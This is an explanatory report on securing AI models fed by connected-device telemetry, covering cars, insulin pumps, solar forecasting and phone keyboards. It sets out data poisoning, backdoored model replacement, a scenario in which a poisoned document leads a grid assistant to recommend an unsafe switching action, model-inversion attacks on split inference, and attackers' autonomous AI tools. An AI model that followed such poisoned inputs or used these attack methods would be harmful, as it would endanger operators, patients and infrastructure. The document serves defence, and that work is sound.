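# Securing AI Systems Fed by Connected Devices: Vehicles, Medical Sensors, Power Systems and Phones

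## How connected devices feed AI models

A connected device is a physical machine with a computer inside it and a network link to other computers, such as a car, glucose sensor, solar inverter or phone. These devices produce telemetry, the measurements and status records that a device or program automatically sends to another system. Companies use telemetry to train AI models, and they run trained models on new telemetry to get predictions, advice or direct commands. A telemetry-fed model is an AI model that takes in telemetry during training, when it is run, or both.

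Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the data. Inference runs the trained model on new input. Both can happen in a data centre or on an edge device, a computer at or near where the data is produced. In guidance that took effect in July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists phones, industrial controllers, vehicles, drones and diagnostic devices among the machines that now run AI locally.

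The security problem comes from data moving in a loop. Devices send readings to models and receive predictions, commands and new versions of the model in return. Someone who tampers with the data at one point can affect everything after it in the loop.

### One reading around the loop

Tesla has published the code of *Fleet Telemetry*, a server that receives data from Tesla cars with the owner's permission, so the data's route is easy to trace. Suppose a delivery company uses this server for its own Teslas and wants a model that predicts which batteries are wearing out. This example follows one reading, the energy in kilowatt-hours that a car takes in while it charges.

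Sensors in the car send their measurements to its on-board computer, which collects them and passes them on. In a factory or hospital ward, a local computer called a gateway often does this job for several devices. The car's computer opens a lasting connection to the company's server, proves the car's identity with a private cryptographic key, and sends vehicle data every 500 milliseconds, according to Tesla's *Available Data*. When the car cannot measure a signal accurately, it marks the value as invalid.

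The server sends the reading to a message broker, a program that accepts messages from many senders and holds them in queues until other programs collect them. Without a broker, the company could lose some readings during a burst of traffic or when a database stalls. Tesla recommends Kafka, a widely used broker. The reading then goes into a data store, where it is kept with records from other cars and earlier months. The server, the broker, the data store and the tools staff use to run them make up the back end, the central systems of the operator or manufacturer.

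Next the company trains its model on the stored readings, matched with records of which batteries later failed. In large operations, this step can start automatically. In the self-driving pipelines that *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) covers, new data triggers an incremental training job, which continues from the existing model. The job saves a candidate model in a repository, and developers then release updates in stages, usually to a small part of the fleet first.

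During inference, the released model estimates the state of the car's battery from its latest charging readings. Its output may be advice, such as to book the car in for a check, or a command, such as to charge it more slowly. Either may change how the car charges, and therefore its next reading. As a result, the model's earlier output influences some of the data in the next round of training.

The attack surface of a system consists of all the points at which an attacker can read, alter or interrupt it. For the delivery company, these are the sensor, the car's key, the wireless link, the server, the broker, the store, the training job and the channel that carries the model's output back. Tesla protects the keys in its cars, but it tells operators to plan for a stolen key and to consider who might have an incentive to submit false data. A driver with a battery warranty claim would have such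 an incentive.

### Four families of devices

Car makers selectively collect driving data to improve driver assistance. Volkswagen Group's *Learning from data* describes a programme in which a car can upload data after its emergency braking assistant intervenes, the driver brakes fully or there is a sudden evasive manoeuvre. The car sends images of its surroundings, sensor detections, its speed, direction and steering angle, and the weather and light conditions. Customers must consent and can withdraw at any time, but the images may also include pedestrians and cyclists who were not asked for consent. According to Škoda's *Volkswagen Group launches initiative for greater road safety* (2026), the group planned to extend the programme from Germany to around 40 European countries from January 2026, and customers receive the improvements as software updates.

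According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, its cars similarly process camera data on board by default, and owners who opt in share clips of at most 30 seconds. A car may generate telemetry and logs continuously, but Tesla collects these clips, which can be several megabytes each, only in limited scenarios, according to its *Data Provision Disclosure*.

Engineers call this arrangement a data flywheel, in which the fleet finds situations that the current model handles badly and these become training data for the next one. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a separate "critic" model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles and feeds the flagged cases into a simulator, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Because collection is selective, anyone who can provoke a trigger, for instance by repeatedly forcing cars to brake hard at one junction,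 can influence what the next model learns from.

Automated insulin dosing is a feedback loop that takes minutes and runs mostly on the patient's body. A wearable continuous glucose monitor sends readings over Bluetooth to an insulin pump. A February 2026 clearance from the FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices, covers SmartGuard, the dosing software in the firmware of Medtronic's pumps. Every five minutes, SmartGuard uses the glucose readings to adjust the background supply of insulin, which the pump delivers. Insulin lowers blood glucose, so each dose affects the readings that follow. Patients still start their own mealtime doses.

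Whether SmartGuard counts as AI depends on the definition. Medtronic describes its method as adaptive control, an engineering technique in which a controller adjusts its own behaviour as it runs. Other systems are closer to machine learning. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* describes CamAPS FX, a phone app, as using an algorithm with "adaptive learning" that changes the insulin supply every 8 to 12 minutes. In the trial set-up of *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of hybrid closed-loop glucose control*, the app also works with a cloud service where people can review the glucose and insulin records. Pryor and colleagues used a neural network to set doses. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that the network needed only 11 kilobytes of storage and gave nearly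 the same doses as the larger algorithm before it. Only six adults used it, for a week each, which is far too few to settle questions of safety, but the result suggests that a learned model can fit on very small hardware.

In medicine, regulation slows the path from collected data to a new model. A manufacturer must submit a change to the FDA if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the change falls within a plan the agency has already cleared. Medtronic's plan, which Innolitics reproduces, covers connecting more compatible devices.

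Electricity grids have people in the loop. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) must match supply to demand at every moment, and thousands of rooftop solar panels make supply hard to see. According to Sheffield Solar's *PV_Live*, the University of Sheffield service of the same name estimates national solar output in near real time, using raw generation data from the firm PassivSystems. Such readings come from a meter or from an inverter, which converts a panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current. The service has readings from only a sample of installations and scales them up to the whole country. Scaling adds errors because the sample may be unrepresentative and the total installed capacity is uncertain. It also makes one false reading count for many installations.

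Quartz Solar, a machine-learning forecast from the non-profit Open Climate Fix, uses live generation data, weather predictions and satellite images, according to Open Climate Fix's *GB National Solar Forecast*. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) originally planned to train the models on historical data and then calibrate the forecasts against live solar readings. Control-room staff use the forecasts, which extend up to 36 hours ahead, to decide how much generating capacity to hold in reserve. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* puts the saving at about £30 million a year, and Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) reports that the forecast is 2.8 times more accurate than the tools it replaced. Solar output peaked at 14,023 megawatts on 8 July 2025, when it met 40 per cent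 of the country's demand. A forecast error of, for example, 10 per cent at that moment would have been about 1,400 megawatts. Holding more reserve does not affect solar output, so the feedback comes from forecasters comparing their predictions with the output that followed.

Finally, a phone keyboard suggests the next word. Its input is what the user types, and each suggestion the user accepts or ignores provides new data. Typed text is very private, and keyboards were among the first uses researchers had in mind for federated learning (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026, in *Trustworthy Edge AI*). In this method, each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's typing and sends the changes in the weights to a server. The server combines the changes from many phones into a better shared model and sends that back.

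### Where training and inference take place

The four families differ mainly in where the computing happens. In central training, devices send their data to the back end, which trains one model for everyone. In on-device inference, the trained model runs on the car, pump or phone itself, so it can respond quickly and work without a connection. In federated learning, the raw data stays on the devices, which send model updates to a server that combines them. In split inference, the device runs the first part of a model and sends the intermediate results to a server, which runs the rest.

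Most deployments mix these layouts. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that developers usually train edge models centrally, and that devices with local inference still tend to rely on the cloud for model updates, coordination, telemetry or fallback. Volkswagen's cars use on-board computing to brake, while the company improves the software centrally. A keyboard can combine federated learning with on-device inference. We can therefore infer very little about who can access the data from the fact that the AI runs on the device, and the Centre cautions that edge AI does not guarantee privacy.

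### What AI adds to the ordinary risks

Connected equipment was a security problem before it was linked to AI models. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes industrial devices that ship with default passwords and few means of updating, and factories that postpone security fixes because installing them would stop the production line. The paper gives the example of the Mirai botnet, whose operators took over insecure connected devices and used them to flood other parts of the internet with traffic.

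Security engineers sort such harms by three properties they try to preserve, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint advisory on deploying AI systems securely* defines cyber security in terms of them. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Someone who steals a car's telemetry breaches it, and may learn how a person drives even if the records contain no locations. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or software without permission. A falsified glucose value that makes a pump deliver too much insulin violates it. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An insulin controller that loses contact with its sensor has an availability problem, so the US rules for these devices require manufacturers to show that therapy stays safe when a connection drops. Which property matters most depends on the device. The worst harm from a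 keyboard is probably a leak, whereas a wrong dose is a greater danger to a patient with a pump.

Feeding telemetry to a model widens the attack surface in four ways. The most basic is that incoming data can change how the system behaves later. In an ordinary monitoring system, a false reading produces a false entry on a screen. If the operator trains a model on that reading, it can also change how the model treats other devices, including ones the attacker never touched. Doing this deliberately is called data poisoning.

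Training also gives companies a reason to gather data in one place and keep it. A manufacturer that wanted only to diagnose faults could discard most readings soon after they arrived. By contrast, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* reports that Tesla has collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data. A thief who gets into such a store obtains the history of a whole fleet. Tesla urges operators who receive its telemetry to collect only the data they need, only as often as they need it. Deleting the stored data does not remove all the risk, because attackers can sometimes recover information about it from the trained model, as Sen and Dasgupta point out.

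Errors also last longer in a model than in a database. Suppose the delivery company discovers that a batch of faulty sensors misreported charging energy for a month. Staff can correct the stored records, but that does not change the model trained on them. Training has spread the influence of the bad readings across many weights, and no one can identify which ones to repair. The company has to retrain on clean data or return to an older version, which it can do only if it kept that version and knows which readings went into it. Incremental training makes the problem worse because each new model starts from its predecessor and may inherit the fault. Federated learning makes the problem even harder to fix because the server never held the raw readings and cannot search them.

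Finally, model updates open a path back to the devices. An attacker who controls one car can falsify its data, but one who controls the update server can reach every car that trusts it. Sen and Dasgupta warn that compromised update servers can spread malicious code widely. Ordinary software updates already carry this risk, in medical equipment as well as cars. One new screenless insulin pump, for example, receives updates through the patient's phone (Patient Care Online, 2026). Models add to the risk because their makers may want to replace them often, and because reviewers can read changes to program code but not changes to weights. *AdaptAV* (2026) proposes a system in which a large model in the cloud keeps retraining a car's small vision model on its most recent images and sends it back immediately. Such a system could adapt to an unfamiliar road much sooner than one updated at a yearly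 service, but it would leave little time to check each new model. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to treat models as critical software, sign them digitally, and have each device verify the signature before loading one.

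## Mapping the attack surface and choosing where data and models sit

The delivery company cannot guard its cars, server, data store and training job equally well, so it has to decide what to protect first. To decide, security engineers map the system by listing its devices, models and services, drawing the data flows between them and marking the trust boundaries. Then they note who could read, write or stop traffic at each boundary, and rank these possible attacks by the physical harm they could cause.

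### Drawing the map

The first list of AI systems is usually too short, because AI is often built into equipment that nobody bought as AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore asks operators of edge AI to include rule-based automation and features embedded in purchased devices. It asks them to record what each system does, whether it affects a physical process, what could happen if it fails and whether a manual fallback exists. It also asks them to audit every script, service account and automated process that logs in without a human, because an attacker could steal and use its credentials. The delivery company's training job, for instance, needs standing access to the data store.

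Network equipment is also easy to overlook. A water utility may reach a remote pump through a cellular modem that a contractor installed years ago. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has warned that such modems may be missing from both documentation and routine scans, according to *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) by Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines.

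The next step is to map the data flows. The Canadian Centre suggests recording what data each system collects, where it is stored, whether any of it is personal and whether it goes to outside servers. Many devices ship with cloud services switched on, so staff should compare the map with the traffic that leaves the building.

Operators often know least about the flow in the other direction, from the model back to the equipment. In 2026 the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, ran a survey on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 26 per cent of AI deployments already in operation could write data or commands back to control systems, and that respondents were unsure about another 26 per cent. Such a system typically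 joins an AI platform, a cloud host and an equipment vendor, and none of the three documents whether the combined system can send commands. In a second survey, described in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), only 11.9 per cent of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations. Nozomi sells security products for these networks and co-sponsored the survey, so it has an interest in showing that few companies have done this.

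A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. Some boundaries lie inside a single company, as on the delivery company's map.

| Trust boundary | Who could write there | Who could read there | Who could stop traffic there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to telemetry server | The driver; anyone holding the car's private key | Server staff; anyone who breaks the encryption | Anyone who jams the wireless link or floods the server |
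| Data store to training job | Database administrators; any driver whose readings reached the store | Data scientists; possibly the cloud provider | Database administrators; the cloud provider |
| Model repository to live service | Developers with release rights; anyone who steals their accounts | The same people | Whoever runs the repository |
| Live service to workshop or car | Whoever controls the live service | Workshop staff | The network operator; whoever controls the live service |

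The driver appears in the second row even though the driver has no database account. A false reading that passes the server's checks moves inward with the genuine ones and looks like the company's own data by the time it reaches the training job. The company should therefore mark a boundary wherever the use of data changes, even if the data never leaves the building.

The company can list what attackers might do at each boundary by using ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, from reconnaissance to the final harm, and includes case studies. For each row of the map, staff ask which techniques that kind of access allows. A driver who can write readings could try data poisoning, or evasion, which means crafting an input that a trained model misjudges. Someone who can query the live service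 thousands of times could try to copy the model from its answers. A thief with a developer's account could replace the model with one that contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when a chosen trigger is present. ATLAS focuses on AI, so an operator whose model controls machinery also needs MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems.

A list of attack techniques can miss how an incident spreads. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that helps electricity grid staff diagnose faults. An attacker alters a document source that the assistant relies on, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. Parts of this event would be classed as prompt injection, data poisoning and supply-chain compromise, but those labels don't explain why one bad document ends up straining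 neighbouring parts of the grid. The strain spreads because dependent tools reuse the same information, so the map should show which components many others rely on.

### Ranking by physical consequence

The Canadian Centre sorts systems into three tiers: safety-critical, business-critical and operational. To place a system, an operator can use the Centre's "1 device" exercise, which involves choosing one real device and answering four questions about it. What does it decide on its own? Which inputs influence those decisions? What happens if it fails or an attacker takes it over? What is the fallback when its AI stops working or becomes untrustworthy?

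An automated insulin pump is safety-critical. Its software adjusts the dose on its own, mainly from one glucose sensor, and a falsely high reading could cause a dangerous fall in blood glucose within hours. The fallback is a preset rate, plus a patient who notices that something is wrong and does a finger-prick test.

The delivery company's battery model only recommends workshop visits, based on charging readings and repair records. If it fails, some vans get needless checks and others break down, but mechanics can go back to servicing by mileage. The company might classify it as business-critical. If the company later lets the model set charging speeds, the model will be making decisions on its own, and its tier may change even though the model itself is the same. The Centre therefore ties the inventory to change management, so that a new capability triggers a new review.

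A simple program can belong in the top tier. In one of the Centre's examples, an attacker raises a pressure alarm's trigger from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. The alarm uses no machine learning, but the change could still wreck a boiler.

Where the consequences are severe and the fallback is weak, the Centre advises operators to prioritize safety mechanisms, network separation and human override. Attacks on American water utilities in July 2026 support that advice. The attackers reached programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, and changed their passwords and network addresses so staff lost contact with them. According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the damage depended partly on whether a controller operated equipment or only monitored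 it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. An intrusion that is only a nuisance at one site could therefore cause flooding at another.

### How often attackers succeed

Ranking by consequence avoids relying on the likelihood of attack, which nobody can estimate very well. Most published figures count exposed systems, which anyone on the internet can reach and a scanning company can count from outside. Compromised systems, which an attacker has entered, are much harder to count because victims may not notice a break-in and many do not report it.

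Censys found about 134,000 exposed hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024. Around 70 per cent were on consumer and mobile networks, where registration records list the telephone company instead of the utility or factory that owns the equipment. A researcher who finds one of these hosts may therefore have no way to warn its owner.

Censys found exposed AI software at 164,088 internet addresses in October 2025 and at 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63 per cent, as reported in Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). The largest group, 113,926 hosts, ran n8n, a tool that connects AI agents to other services and stores the credentials for them. Of the n8n servers that disclosed their version, 76.1 per cent ran one listed as affected by at least one critical vulnerability. Some of these servers may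 have other protections that would keep an attacker out. But a company that uses such a tool to pass telemetry to a model keeps the credentials for several systems on one machine.

These counts also depend heavily on method. Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory found exposed OT devices at 1.77 million addresses in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026). That is about 13 times the Censys figure, probably partly because the teams defined OT differently, with many building-management products in the larger count, and partly because the larger count added up observations over a whole year. Either series can show a trend but not a reliable total.

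Moreover, neither reveals much about cars, insulin pumps or phones. These devices generally open connections outward rather than accept unsolicited ones, so an internet scan does not find them. Their makers are mainly exposed through the back end, which is also where ordinary attacks begin. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations started through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

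The counts of actual attacks are far smaller. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. In the American water sector, SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports CISA's count of more than 100 internet-exposed systems targeted during July. Not all of these systems were necessarily compromised, but utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI, including lost water pressure and flooding. CISA reported that the activity led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. In August the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers. That activity stopped short of damage. The attackers were mainly scouting and testing, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in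 the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*.

Since the autumn, several agencies have reported that AI is increasing the pace of attacks. In November 2026 the NCSC described a marked rise since September in attacks using autonomous tools, some of which broke into organisations' systems or disrupted their services. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC judges that the attackers exploit no new vulnerabilities, but that such tools can now find within minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the tools are also cheap to run, because attackers pair them with inexpensive open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

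*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US agency CISA, reports "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA gave no number, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* points out. On 5 December the FBI added that campaigns running since at least October had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. It advised organisations to watch their exposed online services, supplier portals and cloud systems, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

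The 100 systems targeted in a single month and the more than 40,000 exposed industrial hosts that Censys found in the United States don't give a meaningful attack rate. The 100 are attempts in one sector, the 40,000 cover every sector, and CISA and Censys may not count the same kind of thing. Operators can safely conclude that an exposed device with a weak password now has less time before someone finds it. Any annual probability of attack for a particular fleet remains a guess, so operators should test how their plans change when they vary it.

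### What an attacker gains under each layout

The operator can also change the attack surface by moving the data and the models. The four layouts from the previous section differ in what they expose to an attacker at the device, at the centre and on the network between them.

| Layout | From one device | From the centre | From the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central training and inference | That device's readings; the chance to send false ones in its name | The fleet's stored readings, the model and any command channel | Readings and commands if the encryption fails; otherwise the power to delay or block them, which halts predictions |
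| On-device inference, central training | Its readings and a copy of the model | The training data; the power to send every device an altered model | The power to block updates, while devices keep working on the old model |
| Federated learning | Its raw data and the shared model; the chance to send false updates | Individual model updates, unless the system hides them, and control of the shared model; no raw data | Updates if the encryption fails; the power to exclude chosen devices from training |
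| Split inference | Its raw data and the first part of the model | Intermediate values from every device in use, the rest of the model and control of the results | Intermediate values if the encryption fails; the power to stop inference |

When a model runs on the device, anyone who can open the device can get a copy of the model. Federated updates can also leak information about the data used to produce them. Later sections cover both problems. The table is simplified, because a company that runs its model on the device may still upload readings for diagnosis, in which case its centre holds almost as much data as under the first layout.

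The right choice depends mainly on which loss would do the most harm. An insulin pump has to keep working without a connection, so its model should run on a device the patient wears. A national solar forecast needs readings from many sites, which suits a central model. For sensitive data, the Canadian Centre recommends local processing with compact models where feasible, and approved environments for data that has to be sent elsewhere. The delivery company could reasonably keep its battery model central if it collects only charging data. If it also collected location records, a theft of the central data would reveal where every driver had been.

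### What intermediate values reveal

Split inference may not keep input data private, even though the server never receives the raw input. It receives the output of a neural network's first layers, which may contain nearly all the information in the input.

Suppose a device holds two readings, 7 and 3, and sends the output of its first layer, which is their sum and difference, 10 and 4. An attacker who knows what the layer does can add the two outputs and halve the result to get 7, or subtract them and halve the result to get 3, so the layer has removed no information. Real networks do discard some information, often by replacing every negative number with zero. If the readings were 3 and 7, the difference would be −4 and the device would send 10 and 0. The attacker would learn the total, and that the second reading was at least as large as the first, but not the exact values.

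With thousands of values, an attacker can no longer recover the input by simple arithmetic and has to approximate it. The device runs its layers *f* on the private input *x* and sends the server *z* = *f*(*x*). An attacker who knows *f* can start with a random guess *x′* and keep adjusting it to shrink the squared distance between *f*(*x′*) and *z*, usually with a penalty for guesses that do not look like natural inputs. An attacker who does not know *f* but can feed it chosen inputs can collect pairs of inputs and outputs and train a second network to turn outputs back into inputs.

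Zecheng He, Tianwei Zhang and Ruby Lee tested attacks of this kind in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (2019), using small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. When the network split after an early layer, they recovered close copies of the images. The copies became worse as more layers ran on the device. They also recovered recognisable images when the attacker held only the server's half of the network and could not query the device's half.

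The experiment used images, so the attack may work better or worse on telemetry. A colour photo in the experiment had 3,072 values, whereas a day of glucose readings at five-minute intervals has 288. Having fewer values to recover may help the attacker, but recovery would be harder if the first part of the model compresses those 288 values into a handful. An operator can find out by running the attack on its own model before release.

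Encrypting the connection protects the intermediate values from eavesdroppers but not from the server, which needs them to finish the calculation. Operators can run more layers on the device, which uses more battery and time, or add random noise to the values, which makes the predictions less accurate. They can also use confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data from whoever operates the server. Until an operator has tested its own split between device and server, it should treat the intermediate values like raw readings.

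### Why one shared failure outweighs many small ones

Every layout in the table has a centre that reaches every device. To see how much this matters, suppose a manufacturer has connected 100,000 home batteries to one back end. Each battery has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of being compromised through some weakness of its own, such as a stolen key, so the manufacturer should expect 100 compromised batteries a year. If the break-ins are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, and the number will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 95 years out of 100.

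If an attacker also has a 1 per cent chance each year of taking over the back end and, through it, every battery, the expected loss from this route is 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 batteries a year, ten times as many. On average, though, this route causes no losses in 99 years out of 100 and 100,000 in the other. The chance of at least one such takeover in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent.

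The higher average is already a reason to protect the back end first, and the correlation between failures would be a reason even if the averages were equal. If the chance of a back-end compromise were 0.1 per cent, both routes would cause 100 battery failures a year on average. A repair team that can visit 500 homes a month could deal with 100 scattered failures in under a week, but would need 200 months, nearly 17 years, to visit the 100,000 homes affected by a back-end compromise. A remote repair would be far quicker, but the manufacturer would have to send it through the back end that the attacker had just controlled.

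Failures that happen together also affect the electricity grid more than scattered ones. If each battery can supply 5 kilowatts, 100 failures spread over a year have no noticeable effect, while 100,000 batteries switching off together remove up to 500 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized power station produces. An average counts every failure equally, although in a physical system the hundred-thousandth is usually much worse than the first because the spare capacity and repair crews ran out long before.

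Dividing the fleet reduces this risk without changing the average loss. With ten separate back ends of 10,000 batteries each, and a 1 per cent chance of compromise for each back end, the expected loss is still 1,000 batteries a year. At least one back end is now compromised in about one year in ten instead of one in a hundred, but the loss in such a year is typically 10,000 batteries rather than 100,000. The chance of losing all ten in one year is negligible, but only if they are truly separate, with no shared administrator's account, cloud provider or software supplier.

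In October 2026, attackers compromised the software company ConnectWise and then attempted logins against more than 2,250 downstream customers, according to an FBI post quoted in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026). The post does not give the number of successful logins. Thapa and colleagues warn more generally that organisations that look independent can fail together if they depend on the same data source, model or update channel.

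The 0.1 per cent figure for single devices also doesn't account for correlation. Batteries shipped with the same default password are not independent, since anyone who learns the password for one can use it on the others. The FBI and EPA noticed a similar problem at the water utilities. Contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may have let attackers repeat their success from one customer to the next. Automated tools make this repetition easier. A shared model has the same weakness, because an input that fools one copy will probably fool the others.

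The manufacturer can include all this in its map by labeling each component with the number of devices it can reach. A battery's own key gets a 1, while the shared password and the server that distributes new models each get 100,000.

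## Securing devices and gateways in the field

A home battery's key puts only that battery at risk if no other battery shares the key and nobody can copy it. Manufacturers try to guarantee this with steps that run from the factory until the owner gets rid of the device. These steps also let a server check what software a device has started before accepting its telemetry.

### How a device earns trust

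Each device has its own private key. A security chip or a protected part of the main processor generates the key, uses it only to sign messages and has no command for reading it out. The manufacturer records the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. When a battery connects, the server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and the server checks the signature. The number changes every time, so an eavesdropper can't reuse an old answer. An outsider can't pose as a real battery or a made-up one, and a thief who takes one battery apart learns nothing about the keys in the others. The key does not protect against malicious software on the battery itself, which can pass false messages to the chip for signing.

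Secure boot restricts which software can start. When the device powers up, a small program that the maker fixed permanently in the processor checks the digital signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the application and, if the maker extends the chain that far, the AI model. If an attacker replaces any of these files without the maker's signing key, the device won't run the replacement. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the device also needs a counter that rules out earlier versions. Secure boot can't catch an attack on genuine software while it is running. A device that can't run its only copy of its software stops working, which may be what the attacker wanted, so careful makers store a spare copy.

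Attestation gives the server evidence of whether secure boot took place, which it can't observe directly. As the battery starts, it computes a hash *h*, a short fingerprint, of each program before running it. The security chip then replaces a running value *r* with H(*r* ‖ *h*), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Since software has no other way to change *r* until the next restart, the final value depends on every program and on their order. The chip signs this value together with the server's random number, and the server compares it with the values it expects for approved software. The server can then reject a battery with altered software or allow it only to download an update. The evidence covers the programs the battery started, but doesn't cover what an attacker has done in its memory since. The operator also has to keep the list of expected values up to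 date, because a genuine update that is missing from the list looks the same as an attack.

After a successful check, the server can issue a credential that lasts, for example, 24 hours. A thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for 12 hours on average, compared with five years for a credential that lasts ten years. A thief who still controls the device will receive the next credential too, although a restart and a fresh attestation may expose altered software. Short lifetimes can also lock out legitimate devices. A car that spends a month in an underground garage comes back with an expired credential, so it must be able to renew with its permanent key.

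Revocation ends trust in a device before its credentials expire. The operator adds the device's key to a list that servers and gateways check, and refuses to renew its credentials. This works only after somebody has noticed the theft, and only at gateways that have received the new list. Readings the device sent earlier stay in the data store until staff find and remove them.

A device that its owner sells or scraps may still contain readings, network passwords and a copy of the model. Flash memory often keeps old copies of data in spare cells, so overwriting a file may not remove it. It is more reliable to encrypt the storage from the first day with a key in the security chip, then destroy that key before disposal. A factory reset may leave data behind. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how CERT Polska, a Polish national response team, recovered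 login records from a cellular router that an attacker had reset. The router's older software kept its event log through a reset, so someone who bought such a router second-hand could have read the same log. A broken device can't erase itself, so its operator should revoke the key and destroy the memory chip.

These measures establish which device sent a reading and what software it started, but not whether the reading is true. If a driver interferes with a charging sensor, the car's computer receives a false value, signs it correctly and sends it on. Operators have to catch such readings by other means, which a later section covers.

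### Genuine software with a flaw

In November 2026, researchers from the Hungarian firm PCA Cyber Security showed journalists how they could take over a Volkswagen ID.4's infotainment system from a computer outside the car. Infobae's *Investigadores espiaron conversaciones y siguieron por GPS a un Volkswagen ID.4* (2026) reports that they switched on the hands-free microphone, tracked the car, read messages and contacts from a connected phone, and operated the heating, wipers and sunroof. They got in through four flaws, which PCA calls PerfektBlue, in Bluetooth software that OpenSynergy supplies to several car makers. A signature check would not have helped, because the flawed software was genuine. Once inside, they found an administrator account without a password, according to Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat*.

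The PerfektBlue attack requires the driver to accept a Bluetooth pairing request. Volkswagen said in 2025 that the attacker must also be within five to seven metres, with the ignition on and the infotainment system in pairing mode, according to BeyondMachines' *Bluetooth vulnerabilities called PerfektBlue enable remote hacking of vehicles from major automakers*. heise online's *PerfektBlue* judged the danger from the flaws to be generally much lower than the researchers suggested. However, PCA says some manufacturers may configure the software so that an attacker can reach the flaws before pairing.

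The newer work shows that the flaws are more serious, because the researchers also got past the barrier between the infotainment system and other parts of the car, according to Autotypos' *«Χάκαραν» αυτοκίνητο και απέκτησαν πρόσβαση στο μικρόφωνο και τις λειτουργίες του* (2026). Volkswagen says they could not reach the steering, brakes or accelerator.

According to PCA's advisory, the firm warned Volkswagen on 19 June 2024, and OpenSynergy released patches that September. Volkswagen fixed its newer software fairly quickly, but it did not begin sending the wireless update to cars with software older than version 4.0 until around the start of November 2026, some 28 months after the warning. (Cybernews gives 18 months, apparently counting from a later date.) Some other cars must be taken to a workshop, while those with version 5.6 or newer are not affected. Drivers of unpatched cars can protect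 themselves by refusing pairing requests they did not start.

### Equipment that nobody can patch

Even a car that takes two years to get a patch is better protected than a pump controller whose manufacturer stopped issuing patches ten years ago. Such a controller often has no security chip, secure boot or way to tell users apart, so its operator has to protect it with measures outside the device.

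This approach is usually called zero trust, though it began in office networks. Every request must come with proof of identity, even from inside the network, and defenders plan as if an attacker had already got in. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with several US departments, warns against copying the office version wholesale into plants. Even an ordinary network scan can knock an old controller offline.

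One recommended approach is to put security checks on equipment in front of the controller. Remote users first log in to a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only way in, requires a second proof of identity and can record what they do. Contractors get access only during a set maintenance window. Firewalls divide the network into segments so that a break-in at one does not spread to the rest, and each segment should be able to keep running if the others fail. Where a controller's own protocol has no security, a gateway can wrap its traffic in an encrypted tunnel.

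The data diode, another of the agencies' tools, is a hardware link that carries data in only one direction, which suits telemetry especially well. A plant can send readings through a diode to a model in the cloud, and an attacker who takes over the cloud cannot send anything back through it. The plant loses this protection if the model also has to adjust equipment, because commands need a return path.

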